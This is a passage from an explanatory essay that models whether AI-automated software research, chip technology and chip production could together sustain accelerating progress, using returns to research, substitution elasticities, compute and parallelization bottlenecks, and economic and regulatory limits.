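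Computing power could keep growing during those three years, however. Forethought considers it likely that it will still be growing during a software explosion, and people can keep expanding it afterwards. If it tripled every year, as it did in 2025, it would rise 27-fold, or by about 1.4 orders of magnitude. At the reopening rate in the example, this would allow a further 0.7 orders of magnitude of software progress, a fivefold gain. Software would still be improving, but at about a twelfth of its speed during the explosion. Strictly speaking, the software loop would still be running when the chip technology loop began, though people's work on chips would be keeping it going.

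The gap could be much shorter. AI might take over chip design almost as early as software research. The chip technology loop would also start with far more AI labour after a software explosion, because software that had become 1,000 times as efficient would stay that way when progress stopped. Some of that labour could go into shortening manufacturing delays.

Loops that run in succession can therefore reach the same total as loops that overlap, provided that the chip loops are strong enough to keep going. But they lose the combined strength of running together. After a long gap, a chip technology loop too weak to sustain acceleration alone may bring a burst of better chips and then slow down. Its only support from software would be whatever progress the new chips made possible again.

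## How do the strengths of overlapping loops combine?

Two loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone may be able to sustain it together. Whether they can depends on the returns to research in each technology, how much of the research AI does, and how much progress in one technology speeds up research in the other.

### A single loop

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain why progress in a single loop speeds up when r, the returns to research, is above 1. They measure these returns against cumulative input because a technology builds on all past work on it. For example, if a company doubles its research staff overnight, its software does not become twice as good the next day.

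In their example, 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of that output, 2 units, goes back in as input, so input grows by 1%. Once input reaches 400 units, it needs 4 new units to grow by 1%. If output has doubled to 40, a tenth of it supplies those 4 units and growth stays at 1%. If output has risen to 50 (an r of about 1.3), input grows by 1.25%. If it has risen to 30 (an r of about 0.6), growth falls to 0.75%.

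When AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At an r of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long, and at 1 it takes the same time. At 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate for software, it takes 11% less time, and at 2 it takes 29% less. So if the first doubling takes a year, the fifth takes 16 years at an r of 0.5 and three months at an r of 2.

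Human population growth is a historical example of r above 1. On average, twice as many people produced more than twice as much, because they farmed more and also invented better farming methods. The population took roughly 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

An r below 1 does not rule out an intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* notes that replacing human researchers with AI could by itself make progress very fast, even if progress didn't accelerate any further. An r slightly above 1 may produce acceleration too gradual to matter for years.

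In these equations, any constant r above 1 leads to infinite output at a finite date, because each doubling time is shorter than the last by the same factor and the times add up to a finite total. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes one year, output becomes infinite after about 3.4 years. Physical limits would stop the process well before then. Ord also argues that growth to infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economics-inspired models imply, and that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. The threshold of r = 1 is therefore a better guide to whether progress speeds up than to how extreme it becomes.

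### Two technologies

The general theory comes from the economists' paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Davidson and colleagues model research as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. The smallest such network has two technologies, software and hardware. In each, improvements get harder to find, which slows progress. Each also speeds up progress in the other, because better software and better chips both provide more AI labour.

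Let d_S be the percentage by which software's growth rate falls when software gets 1% better and hardware stays the same, and let d_H be the equivalent for hardware. Let p be the percentage by which software's growth rate rises when hardware gets 1% better, and q the boost in the opposite direction. If each technology is too weak to accelerate alone, they accelerate together when

p × q > d_S × d_H.

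Growth speeds up if the product of the spillovers between software and hardware, p × q, is larger than the product of their diminishing returns, d_S × d_H. To see why, suppose both technologies are growing at steady rates. Software's growth rate stays steady only if the boost from hardware cancels the drag from software's own diminishing returns, so d_S times software's growth rate must equal p times hardware's. In the same way, d_H times hardware's growth rate must equal q times software's. Both equations can hold only if p × q equals d_S × d_H. If p × q is larger, the boosts exceed the drags and growth speeds up.

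As an invented example, suppose AI does all the research, r is 0.6 for software and 0.5 for hardware, and twice the research effort produces improvements twice as fast. A 1% improvement in software slows further progress by about 1.67% (1 divided by 0.6), but it also provides 1% more AI labour, which leaves a net drag of 0.67. For hardware, the net drag is 2 − 1 = 1. Each technology's boost to the other is 1, because a 1% improvement in either provides 1% more AI labour for research on both. The product of the boosts (1) exceeds the product of the drags (0.67), so progress accelerates, although neither loop could accelerate alone.

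A quicker test for this case is to add the two values of r and see whether the total exceeds 1. Here it is 1.1. This test is equivalent to the product test, which can be written as (1/r_S − 1) × (1/r_H − 1) < 1. Multiplying out the brackets gives 1/(r_S × r_H) < 1/r_S + 1/r_H, and multiplying both sides by r_S × r_H gives r_S + r_H > 1.

In the earlier example of joint strength, software that becomes 1.6 times better with each doubling of effort has an r of 0.68, and chips that become 1.4 times better have an r of 0.49. The total is 1.16, and two to the power of 1.16 is the combined gain of 2.24.

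The product test also shows why overlapping progress is not enough without overlapping loops. If people do all the chip research, q is zero, so p × q is also zero, however quickly software and chips improve.

### The whole economy

AI labour also needs money for chips, which comes from the rest of the economy. With this economic feedback included, the condition for explosive growth is

f_Y + f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A / (1 − α) > 1.

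Each f is an automation share, the fraction of tasks in a sector that AI does instead of people. The table defines the terms and shows how much each would contribute if AI did all the work in its sector.

| Term | What AI automates | Calibration | Contribution at full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_Y | Ordinary production of goods and services | No research involved | 1 |
| f_S × r_S | Software research | r_S of about 1 | 1 |
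| f_H × r_H | Hardware research | r_H of 5 | 5 |
| f_A × r_A / (1 − α) | Research on technology in general | r_A of 0.32; labour share, 1 − α, of 0.6 | 0.53 |

The symbol α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labour's share. An r_A of 0.32 means doubling general research effort raises the economy's productivity by about a quarter.

The amount of AI labour is the product of how efficient the software is, how much computing each dollar buys, and how many dollars' worth of chips there are. Its growth rate, g, is therefore the sum of the growth rates of these three factors.

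If AI does a share f_S of the tasks in software research and the number of people stays the same, research effort grows at f_S × g. Software then improves r_S times as fast, at f_S × r_S × g. By the same reasoning, hardware improves at f_H × r_H × g and general technology at f_A × r_A × g.

Spending on chips needs an extra step. Suppose the economy invests a constant share of its output, so that the stock of chips (in dollars) and all other capital eventually grow as fast as output. Output grows through better technology, more capital and more labour. Call its growth rate y. Then

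y = f_A × r_A × g + α × y + (1 − α) × f_Y × g.

Collecting the y terms on one side gives y = f_Y × g + f_A × r_A × g / (1 − α). The division by 1 − α reflects a small loop inside the larger one, in which better technology raises output, some of that output becomes new capital, and the new capital raises output again.

Adding the growth rates of software, hardware and spending gives g multiplied by the left-hand side of the condition. If the left-hand side equals 1, growth in AI labour produces just enough further growth to keep the same pace. If it is less than 1, growth slows towards a rate that depends on people, and if it is more than 1, growth speeds up.

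The software and chip technology loops each have their own term in this condition, but chip production does not. The model includes it as investment in computing hardware, paid for by output that AI helps to produce, and in effect does not distinguish a fab from other things an automated economy can build. Chip production therefore corresponds to f_Y and the general technology term together, which would contribute 1.53 at full automation.

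The assumption of a constant investment share leaves out the possibility that investors put a growing share of output into chips. Spending on chips could then grow much faster than the economy for some years. This would add AI labour without any automation of ordinary production, but the faster growth would end once the share couldn't rise further.

### Thresholds and an example

The calibration implies that if AI automated only software research, it would have to do about 100% of the work before growth became explosive. The threshold is 20% for hardware research alone, 17% if AI does the same share of both kinds of research, and 13% if it does the same share of the work in all four sectors. If AI automated only ordinary production and general research, the threshold would be about 65%.

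Most of these results depend on the large value of r for hardware. An r of 5 means that each doubling of the computing a dollar buys has needed only about 15% more cumulative research. In a fully automated hardware loop, that doubling would also double the AI labour, far exceeding the 15% increase needed. For software, each doubling of efficiency requires twice the research, and the AI labour it adds is only just enough to meet that requirement.

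At equal automation shares, then, adding software to hardware hardly matters, since it lowers the threshold only from 20% to 17%. It matters much more if software is well ahead, as most people expect. Suppose AI does 50% of software research, 10% of hardware research and 5% of the work elsewhere:

0.05 + 0.50 × 1 + 0.10 × 5 + 0.05 × 0.32 / 0.6 ≈ 1.08.

No term reaches 1 on its own. Doubling AI labour raises software research effort by 41% and hardware research effort by only 7%, but with these values of r both software and hardware eventually become 41% better. The rest of the economy adds about 5% more spending on chips. Together these changes multiply AI labour by 1.41 × 1.41 × 1.05, or about 2.1, so each doubling leads to slightly more than another doubling.

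Software and hardware alone add up to exactly 1, which would give steady exponential growth, so progress accelerates only because of the small contribution from the rest of the economy. If r for hardware were 4 instead of 5, the total would be 0.98. Even at 1.08 the acceleration is mild, because a single loop of that strength would make each doubling only about 5% shorter than the last. The paper's own simulation combines full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere, which gives a larger sum of about 1.33, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

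### How much a fading software loop can still contribute

These formulas help show whether it matters that an earlier loop is "still operating" when a later one starts. Suppose AI does all software research and contributes nothing through the wider economy. Progress then accelerates only if the chip technology loop makes up any shortfall in the software loop. The next table shows what share of hardware research AI would have to do for that to happen.

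| Returns to software research | If r for hardware is 5 | If r for hardware is 2 | If r for hardware is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 35% | 70% |
| 0 (software has levelled off) | 20% | 50% | 100% |

In the earlier example of a fading software loop, r is 0.6 halfway to the physical limit. Software progress would seem to be running out by then, but it would still cut the amount of chip research AI has to automate by more than half, from 20% to 8% with the paper's value for hardware. Overlap therefore matters most when chip research is only partly automated or has modest returns.

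The condition for sustained acceleration depends on how much further research improves software, not on the level software has already reached. A software explosion that has ended can therefore give the chip technology loop a head start, but it can't help that loop sustain acceleration.

New chips could change this by reopening software progress. In the earlier example, each order of magnitude of computing power reopens half an order of magnitude of software progress. If AI makes that progress promptly, every gain from chips counts one and a half times. A fully automated chip technology loop with an r of 0.8 would fade on its own, but the extra software progress would raise its strength to 1.2, enough to accelerate. This is the strongest form of stacking for loops that run in succession, but it depends on the reopening rate, which nobody has measured.

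### Multiplying along a loop and adding across loops

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar rule by drawing the process as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the effect when the cause changes by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add the strengths of the loops to get the strength of the whole system.

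The basic model has two loops. In one, better algorithms directly make the next improvement easier or harder to find. In the other, called the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. For example, a 1% improvement in algorithms might raise the rate of discovery by 0.2% directly. It might also make AI 1% more capable, which raises the rate of discovery by another 0.9%. The strengths of the two loops then add up to 1.1. Because this is more than 1, progress accelerates even if the numbers of people and chips stay the same.

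The strengths of the links within a loop multiply, so one weak link makes the whole loop weak. For example, if more capable AI hardly speeds up research, the core loop is weak even if better algorithms improve AI a lot. The strengths of different loops add, so another loop can make up for a weak one.

The simple sum works when only one quantity, such as algorithmic efficiency, builds up over time. When training chips, data and experiment chips also accumulate, Cunningham and colleagues use a matrix, or table of numbers, to record how strongly each quantity speeds up the growth of the others. Progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole system reinforces itself, is above 1. With a few assumptions, they reduce this to a sum of three channels: the core loop, an economic loop that pays for training chips and data, and another that pays for chips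 to run experiments and AI researchers.

In their model, economic output can mean either GDP or the revenue of a single AI company. The second reading, which resembles 80,000 Hours' account of the hardware loop, lets the loop start much earlier, because revenue can pay for chips long before AI visibly affects GDP. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening. However, unless the company is small compared with the chip market, its growing purchases will raise chip prices considerably.

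These rules come from connected work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Cunningham and colleagues build on the network model, and the economist Basil Halperin is an author of both papers. Forethought's advice to add up the values of r also comes from an earlier presentation of the same work. The algebra is sound given its assumptions, but three publications using it are not three separate tests of whether real research behaves this way. Cunningham and colleagues also leave an extension with separate software, hardware and data research for future work, so their estimates can't be used to check the hardware term.

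### How reliable are the inputs?

The value of 5 for hardware is based on data from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) on Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on each chip. For example, r would be 5 if chips had improved by 35% a year while research effort grew by 7%. If chip researchers also benefited from progress elsewhere, such as better design software or materials, their effective effort grew faster than the measured research inputs, and the true r is lower.

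In their Forethought note, Davidson and colleagues also start from about 5 but adjust it. That figure covers all spending on hardware research, including equipment. If human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, r for thinking alone is about 3. They double this to 6 because better chips let developers train more capable models as well as run more copies. They then lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and consider a further reduction because some experts believe the current kind of chip is near its limits.

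The first of these adjustments reverses the result of the worked example. If AI does 10% of the thinking in hardware research, and thinking is 60% of the inputs, the hardware term falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the total from 1.08 to 0.88. If better chips also make each AI researcher more capable, the hardware term doubles to 0.6 and the total goes back above 1. The formula leaves out this effect because it counts AI workers without allowing for their quality. The errors may partly cancel, but no one knows by how much.

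The software value is based on data from chess engines, whose results are easy to measure. Winning more games with the same computing power is a narrower goal than improving a language model, and returns differ widely between kinds of software. Davidson and colleagues list estimates by Epoch AI of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), about 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. With a value of 0.8, software research could not sustain acceleration alone even if it were fully automated, while with a value of 3.5 it could do so once AI did 29% of the research.

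Cunningham and colleagues instead use language models to estimate that r is about 1. If research effort and algorithmic efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, and they estimate that both have tripled each year. But they also cite estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 2.5 times a year at the scale of leading models to 10 times a year when counting every kind of software improvement. With the same growth in research effort, r would be anywhere from 0.83 to 2.1. The growth of research effort is uncertain too, and may now be much faster, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If software progress has not sped up in proportion, r is lower than estimates based on older data.

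These uncertainties matter less for the combined threshold than for software alone. If AI does equal shares of software and hardware research, raising r for software from 0.8 to 3.5 lowers the threshold only from 17% to 12%. Lowering r for hardware from 5 to 3, with software at 1, raises it from 17% to 25%. The case for joint acceleration therefore depends more on whether the past returns to chip research continue than on the returns to software research.

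Returns to chip research will fall as chips approach their physical limits, so the condition could hold at one time and fail later. The condition also assumes that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a lack of work on others. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks between tasks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, but it is uncertain whether it will.

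### Do the loops fail together?

Forethought has also estimated rough probabilities of acceleration. They apply once AI has fully automated the work in each loop, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation, so the overall chances are lower. The note explaining them is presented as rough research, with less confidence than usual in its methods.

Davidson and colleagues give the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration on its own, the chip technology loop 65% and the chip production loop 80%. The estimate for chip production relies more on an argument than on data. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives an r of 1, and any improvement in robot technology raises r above that. Scarce raw materials could lower r, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. The economic model similarly adds a contribution of 1 from automated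 production and 0.53 from better technology.

They estimate a 75% chance that software and chip technology together are strong enough, and a 90% chance for all three loops. If the loops were linked so closely that a weaker one never succeeded where a stronger one failed, a combination would succeed only as often as its most promising loop, which is 65% of the time for software and chip technology. If the two loops' successes were independent, the chance that both were too weak alone would be 0.5 × 0.35 = 17.5%, leaving an 82.5% chance that at least one was strong enough.

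| Loops running | Closest possible link | Forethought's estimate | Independent loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and chip technology | At least 65% | About 75% | At least 82.5% |
| All three | At least 80% | About 90% | At least 96.5% |

The figures for both simple cases are minimums because loops that are too weak alone may still succeed together. Yet Forethought's estimates are lower than the figures for independent loops, which implies that the loops tend to fail together. On these estimates, for instance, the chip technology loop is too weak in at least half of the cases where the software loop is too weak, compared with 35% of cases overall. The estimates are very rough, and changing them by a few percentage points would change the size of this effect.

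Davidson and colleagues explain why such a link is plausible. If extra computing power doesn't make AI much more intelligent, both chip loops are weaker. If extra intelligence doesn't speed up research much, perhaps because people are already close to the limits set by experiments and other practical constraints, all three loops are weaker. The link makes it more likely that the loops are all weak or all strong, since they depend on some of the same facts.

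Shared weaknesses also help explain why the probabilities aren't higher. The central values of r are 1.2 for software, about 4 for chip technology and more than 1 for chip production, or over 6 in total. Forethought gives a 10% chance that the combined loops fail, which would require the total to be less than a sixth of that. Ordinary errors in three separate estimates would rarely all be so large and in the same direction. But a single wrong assumption about what extra intelligence can do for research could cause all three errors, and running more loops together would do little to reduce that risk.

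## Can a slow loop hold back a fast one?

The conditions for acceleration discussed so far assume that research effort grows in step with AI labour. But software research also needs computing power to test ideas, and chip research needs laboratories and test wafers. If these inputs grow more slowly than AI labour, extra labour becomes less and less useful, and the supply of chips may limit the software loop.

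### A thousand times the labour, twice the research

Economists call two inputs complements when a shortage of one limits the value of the other. They measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a firm changes its ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company with an elasticity of 2 will use four times as much computing per employee, while one with an elasticity of 0.5 will use only 1.4 times as much. Inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

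The standard formula for research output R, with equal weights on labour L and computing power C, is

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ = 1 − 1/σ and σ is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes R = 2 / (1/L + 1/C). If labour and computing power both start at 1, so does output. Raising labour to 1,000 gives 2 / (0.001 + 1), or just under 2, so a thousand times the labour only doubles the research. Doubling computing power as well gives 2 / (0.001 + 0.5), or almost 4. Before the extra labour arrived, the same doubling of computing power would have raised output by only a third.

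The next table repeats the calculation for other elasticities. The last two columns each show the effect of doubling one input while the other stays the same, starting from 1,000 times the labour.

| Elasticity | Highest possible output on fixed computing power | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Gain from doubling labour again | Gain from doubling computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | Under 0.1% | 100% |
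| 0.71 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 4% | 91% |
| 0.83 | 32 | 10.4 | 14% | 73% |
| 1 | No limit | 31.6 | 41% | 41% |

Output here means the speed of software progress, so a limit of 32 would still allow a very fast burst. But if improvements keep getting harder to find and research effort can't rise any further, progress slows again. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that with an elasticity below 1 and a fixed stock of chips, a software explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier. If that were so, a constant number of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

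### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate the elasticity using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in each company's ratio of research computing to staff with changes in the price of computing relative to wages. The result was 2.58, which makes labour and computing good substitutes. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. If the two were complements, that share would have fallen.

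The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. When an input's price and its share of spending both rise, this suggests that researchers can't easily do without it. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

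Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two models. The first has somewhat better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate. Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and on a rough guess about spending on research computing. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout, the estimates would not be affected. If the true ratio changed over time, both could be wrong, especially the second, because a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run never changes.

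The evidence is too thin to settle the elasticity, but it shows that the dispute depends on how well results from small experiments carry over to large models. If they carry over reliably, a company can run many useful experiments with the compute needed for one large one. This removes the bottleneck in the second model only if AI keeps getting better at it, so that the compute needed per useful experiment falls as fast as the number of AI researchers grows.

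### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson had already argued that AI could do this in an April 2025 research note for Forethought on compute bottlenecks. He was responding to researchers at Epoch AI, who had used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing as a guide. With equal weights, that elasticity would limit software progress to about six times its current speed. Estimates from across the economy imply limits between about 2 and 100 times the current speed.

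Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also describe adding more workers, whereas AIs doing research would also become smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone in their field were as good as its best people. Long-run estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever has become abundant, and AI might do this in days or weeks.

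His most direct argument is that if better algorithms make software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and that frontier models keep getting larger. Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI computing power, yet algorithms have not improved more slowly. This is good evidence that such experiments are not strictly essential. It doesn't show how research would go on a fixed stock of chips, because total computing power was growing rapidly during those years.

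Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. At that elasticity, bottlenecks would hardly matter while AI labour grew by the first one to three orders of magnitude, but would matter a great deal after five. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute rises by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware. He rejects lower elasticities partly because he finds a speed limit below 10 implausible, a judgement based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. Someone who finds a low limit plausible has little reason to accept his range.

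Tadepalli's 49% chance of a software explosion does not help decide between them, because his model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power that runs their experiments. A serious shortage of experiments would lower the figure.

### When research can't be divided any further

Even with plenty of computing power, a million AI researchers are useful only if they can work on different things at the same time. If two teams invent the same algorithm, the second invention adds almost nothing. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models leave out this limit. The models include duplicated work, but in them each doubling of researchers still speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

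Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process several times. A good simulator would let them test more ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", a term that also covers systems that coordinate teams of AI agents. In his model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing up their work.

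Three outcomes are possible once AI does all the research. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs, but a slower one. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

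This makes the historical returns to research weaker evidence that the software loop can sustain acceleration. In Trammell's model, the loop still can't do so if r is below 1, but an r of 1.2 is no longer enough to show that it can. AI agents may be easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and start with identical knowledge, so the limit could jump when they take over. But identical agents also tend to make the same mistakes. Smarter agents could speed up research without any increase in their number. Nobody has measured how quickly the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large teams of agents the same problem for a fixed time and seeing when adding more stops helping.

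The two chip loops would affect this limit differently. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each experiment contains calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, and only a technical advance such as faster chips can shorten that sequence. A company held back by this wait would gain more from the chip technology loop than from more fabs making the same chips.

### When automation is fast enough

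Tasks that AI can't yet do are another bottleneck. In the final part of their network model, Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the case for explosive growth "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". Tadepalli's model of software research has an exact version of this condition on the speed of automation.

Suppose AI labour is unlimited but can do only a share α of the tasks. Research output can then be at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what people alone would produce, where σ is now the elasticity between tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5 and half the tasks automated, the limit is 4. Unlimited AI labour on half the tasks doubles output, as in the first example, and moving all the people to the other half doubles it again. Automating three quarters of the tasks raises the limit to 16.

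Automation is fast enough if this limit more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink by more than 29% with each doubling of effort. The threshold is 24% at an elasticity of 0.61, which Tadepalli uses, and 38% at 0.3. Some tasks can always remain human, as long as their share keeps shrinking at this pace. The efficiency of AI labour must also grow quickly enough to make use of the higher limit, and neither kind of progress can replace the other.

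Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. His central estimate is that the limit doubles 3.45 times for each doubling of effort. This implies that the human share shrinks by about 60%, well over the 24% needed. But the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22 doublings, so automation might also be too slow. He estimates that the efficiency of AI labour doubles 1.07 times, and this is the tighter constraint in 80% of his simulations.

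If automation is fast enough, people stop being the bottleneck. But automating the work doesn't add computing power for experiments or laboratories for chip research, so a fully automated company could still run short of both.

### Weak links in the wider economy

Past automation has been much slower. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the human share halved about every 40 years. Jones and Tonetti obtained these figures by asking ChatGPT to classify lists of tasks, and they call the measurement "heroic".

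Their paper treats the remaining human tasks as weak links, so output can't grow far beyond what the scarcest task allows. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share x of all costs, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − x))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. Infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by 50% at the same elasticity, but by only 18% at the elasticity of 0.3 that they prefer.

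New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In the preliminary version of March 2026, this process is very slow if AI continues the pattern of private business, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer sector, growth is close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Charles Jones (2026) concludes more generally in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't accelerate much until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

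Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar reasoning to research itself. When machines get 1% better at the tasks they already do, progress immediately speeds up by 1% multiplied by their share of research spending, or 0.4% if that share is 40%. As AI improves, its tasks become cheaper, spending moves to the tasks it can't do, and further improvements matter less. Giving AI more tasks raises the machines' share, which makes further improvements matter more.

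The disagreement with people who expect an explosion is largely about how soon automation happens. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply on a personal blog, predicts earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti consider, and therefore growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's results for GDP are also a poor guide to the chip loops. Nursery teachers and electricians are weak links in the economy as a whole, but a chip factory can expand without more nursery teachers. Its expansion depends on the links in its own supply chain, such as packaging, which is already in short supply.

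### What bottlenecks change about stacking

Complementarity affects the software loop more than the chip loops. If software becomes 1% more efficient, a company gets 1% more AI labour but, on the pessimistic view, can run only as many large experiments as before. If its stock of chips becomes 1% more powerful, it can run 1% more AI researchers and 1% more experiments. With fully automated research, doubling computing power therefore doubles research output whatever the elasticity is. A low elasticity mainly reduces what software can achieve without new chips.

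The test for joint acceleration can include this. Suppose AI does all the research, and software research and chip research both need labour and computing power in the same way. Let s be the percentage by which research output rises when labour alone rises by 1%. Software and chips then accelerate together if

s × r_S + r_H > 1.

If only labour matters, s is 1 and the test is the same as the earlier one, which adds the two returns to research. In the earlier example, r was 0.6 for software and 0.5 for hardware. An s of 0.5 lowers the total from 1.1 to 0.8, so the loops no longer sustain acceleration. With an elasticity of 0.83 and 1,000 times the labour, s is about 0.2 and the total is about 0.62.

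Bottlenecks thus weaken the claim that two loops can succeed together when neither could alone. If labour is abundant and s is close to zero, acceleration depends on whether the chip loops are strong enough on their own. If AI did all the research, Forethought's central estimate of about 4 for chip technology would be more than enough, but a value below 1 would not.

Software would still improve, but its pace would depend on chips. With an r of 1.2 and s at zero, each doubling of computing power eventually makes software about 2.3 times as efficient. New chips would let researchers test ideas they already have, so a stalled software loop could restart without the new kinds of algorithms that the reopening argument required.

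This formula leaves out some bottlenecks in chip research. If AI labour can't substitute for laboratory equipment, even a fully automated chip technology loop may slow down until factories make more of that equipment. The chip production loop could supply it, since robots that build fabs could also build test lines. Each later loop would then provide something that an earlier one needs, but the earlier one might wait a long time for it.

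### Competing for the same chips

The loops also compete for chips. A chip that runs a software experiment can't simulate a new chip design or direct a robot at the same time, and AI companies also need chips to train models and serve customers. If a company moves a fifth of its software research to chip design, software progress slows at once, while the better chips arrive much later.

Dividing AI labour between the loops slows the start of an explosion more than it changes whether one can happen. If software research always gets half the available AI labour, doubling the total still doubles the labour for software. The conditions for acceleration depend on that growth, so they hold for any constant split. They could fail if labour kept shifting away from a loop that was contributing most of the acceleration.

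A severe bottleneck can even make it easier for the loops to share resources. In the first example, software research has 1,000 units of labour but only 1 unit of computing power for experiments. Reassigning 900 units of labour to chip design would reduce software research by less than 1%. Software that has become 1,000 times as efficient also needs only a thousandth as many chips to run the same number of AI workers. The loops would compete mainly for the computing power that runs software experiments and chip simulations, and much less for the computing power that runs the AI workers.

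It also matters who decides how to divide computing power. A company that wants the best model this year has little reason to give up experiments for chips that its competitors could also buy. Tadepalli leaves this division to future research, so his model can't show how much would be lost to this competition.

### Limits outside the loops

Some shortages would persist even if AI did all the research and ran every factory. Cunningham and colleagues name electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on computing power. They also think political and regulatory constraints could slow deployment substantially, even if the technical conditions for acceleration hold.

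Power mainly limits the number of chips. Forethought considers a 100-fold rise in AI's share of electricity possible. If the number of chips doubled every year and each drew the same power, they would use up that increase in less than seven years. More efficient chips would delay that point, so the chip technology loop can relieve a shortage that the chip production loop makes worse. Material shortages would also affect chip production more than the other loops, and finding substitutes or opening new mines takes time.

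More AI labour does little to speed up a permit if a public authority has to hold hearings or wait for an environmental study. Environmental permits have already delayed TSMC's American plans, as Thubron reported. A government that wanted faster construction could change the rules, so this limit depends more on politics than on technology.

Regulation can affect every loop, including software, which has the fewest physical constraints. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between work that AI could do and work that it does, because companies may keep employing people where adoption is slow or the law requires it. Suppose the law reserved for people tasks that make up 5% of research costs, and AI became infinitely productive at the rest. If no more people took up the reserved tasks, then under Jones and Tonetti's formula, output could reach at most 20 times its original level at an elasticity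 of 0.5, and 3.6 times at 0.3. Moving more people into those tasks would raise both limits.

War could reverse progress in the chip loops. If a conflict stopped production at TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, fewer fabs could make new chip designs, and much of the growth in computing power would end. AI companies elsewhere could keep improving software on the chips they already had, but their main limit would then be how few experiments they could run.

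## How do delays in each loop set the speed of the whole?

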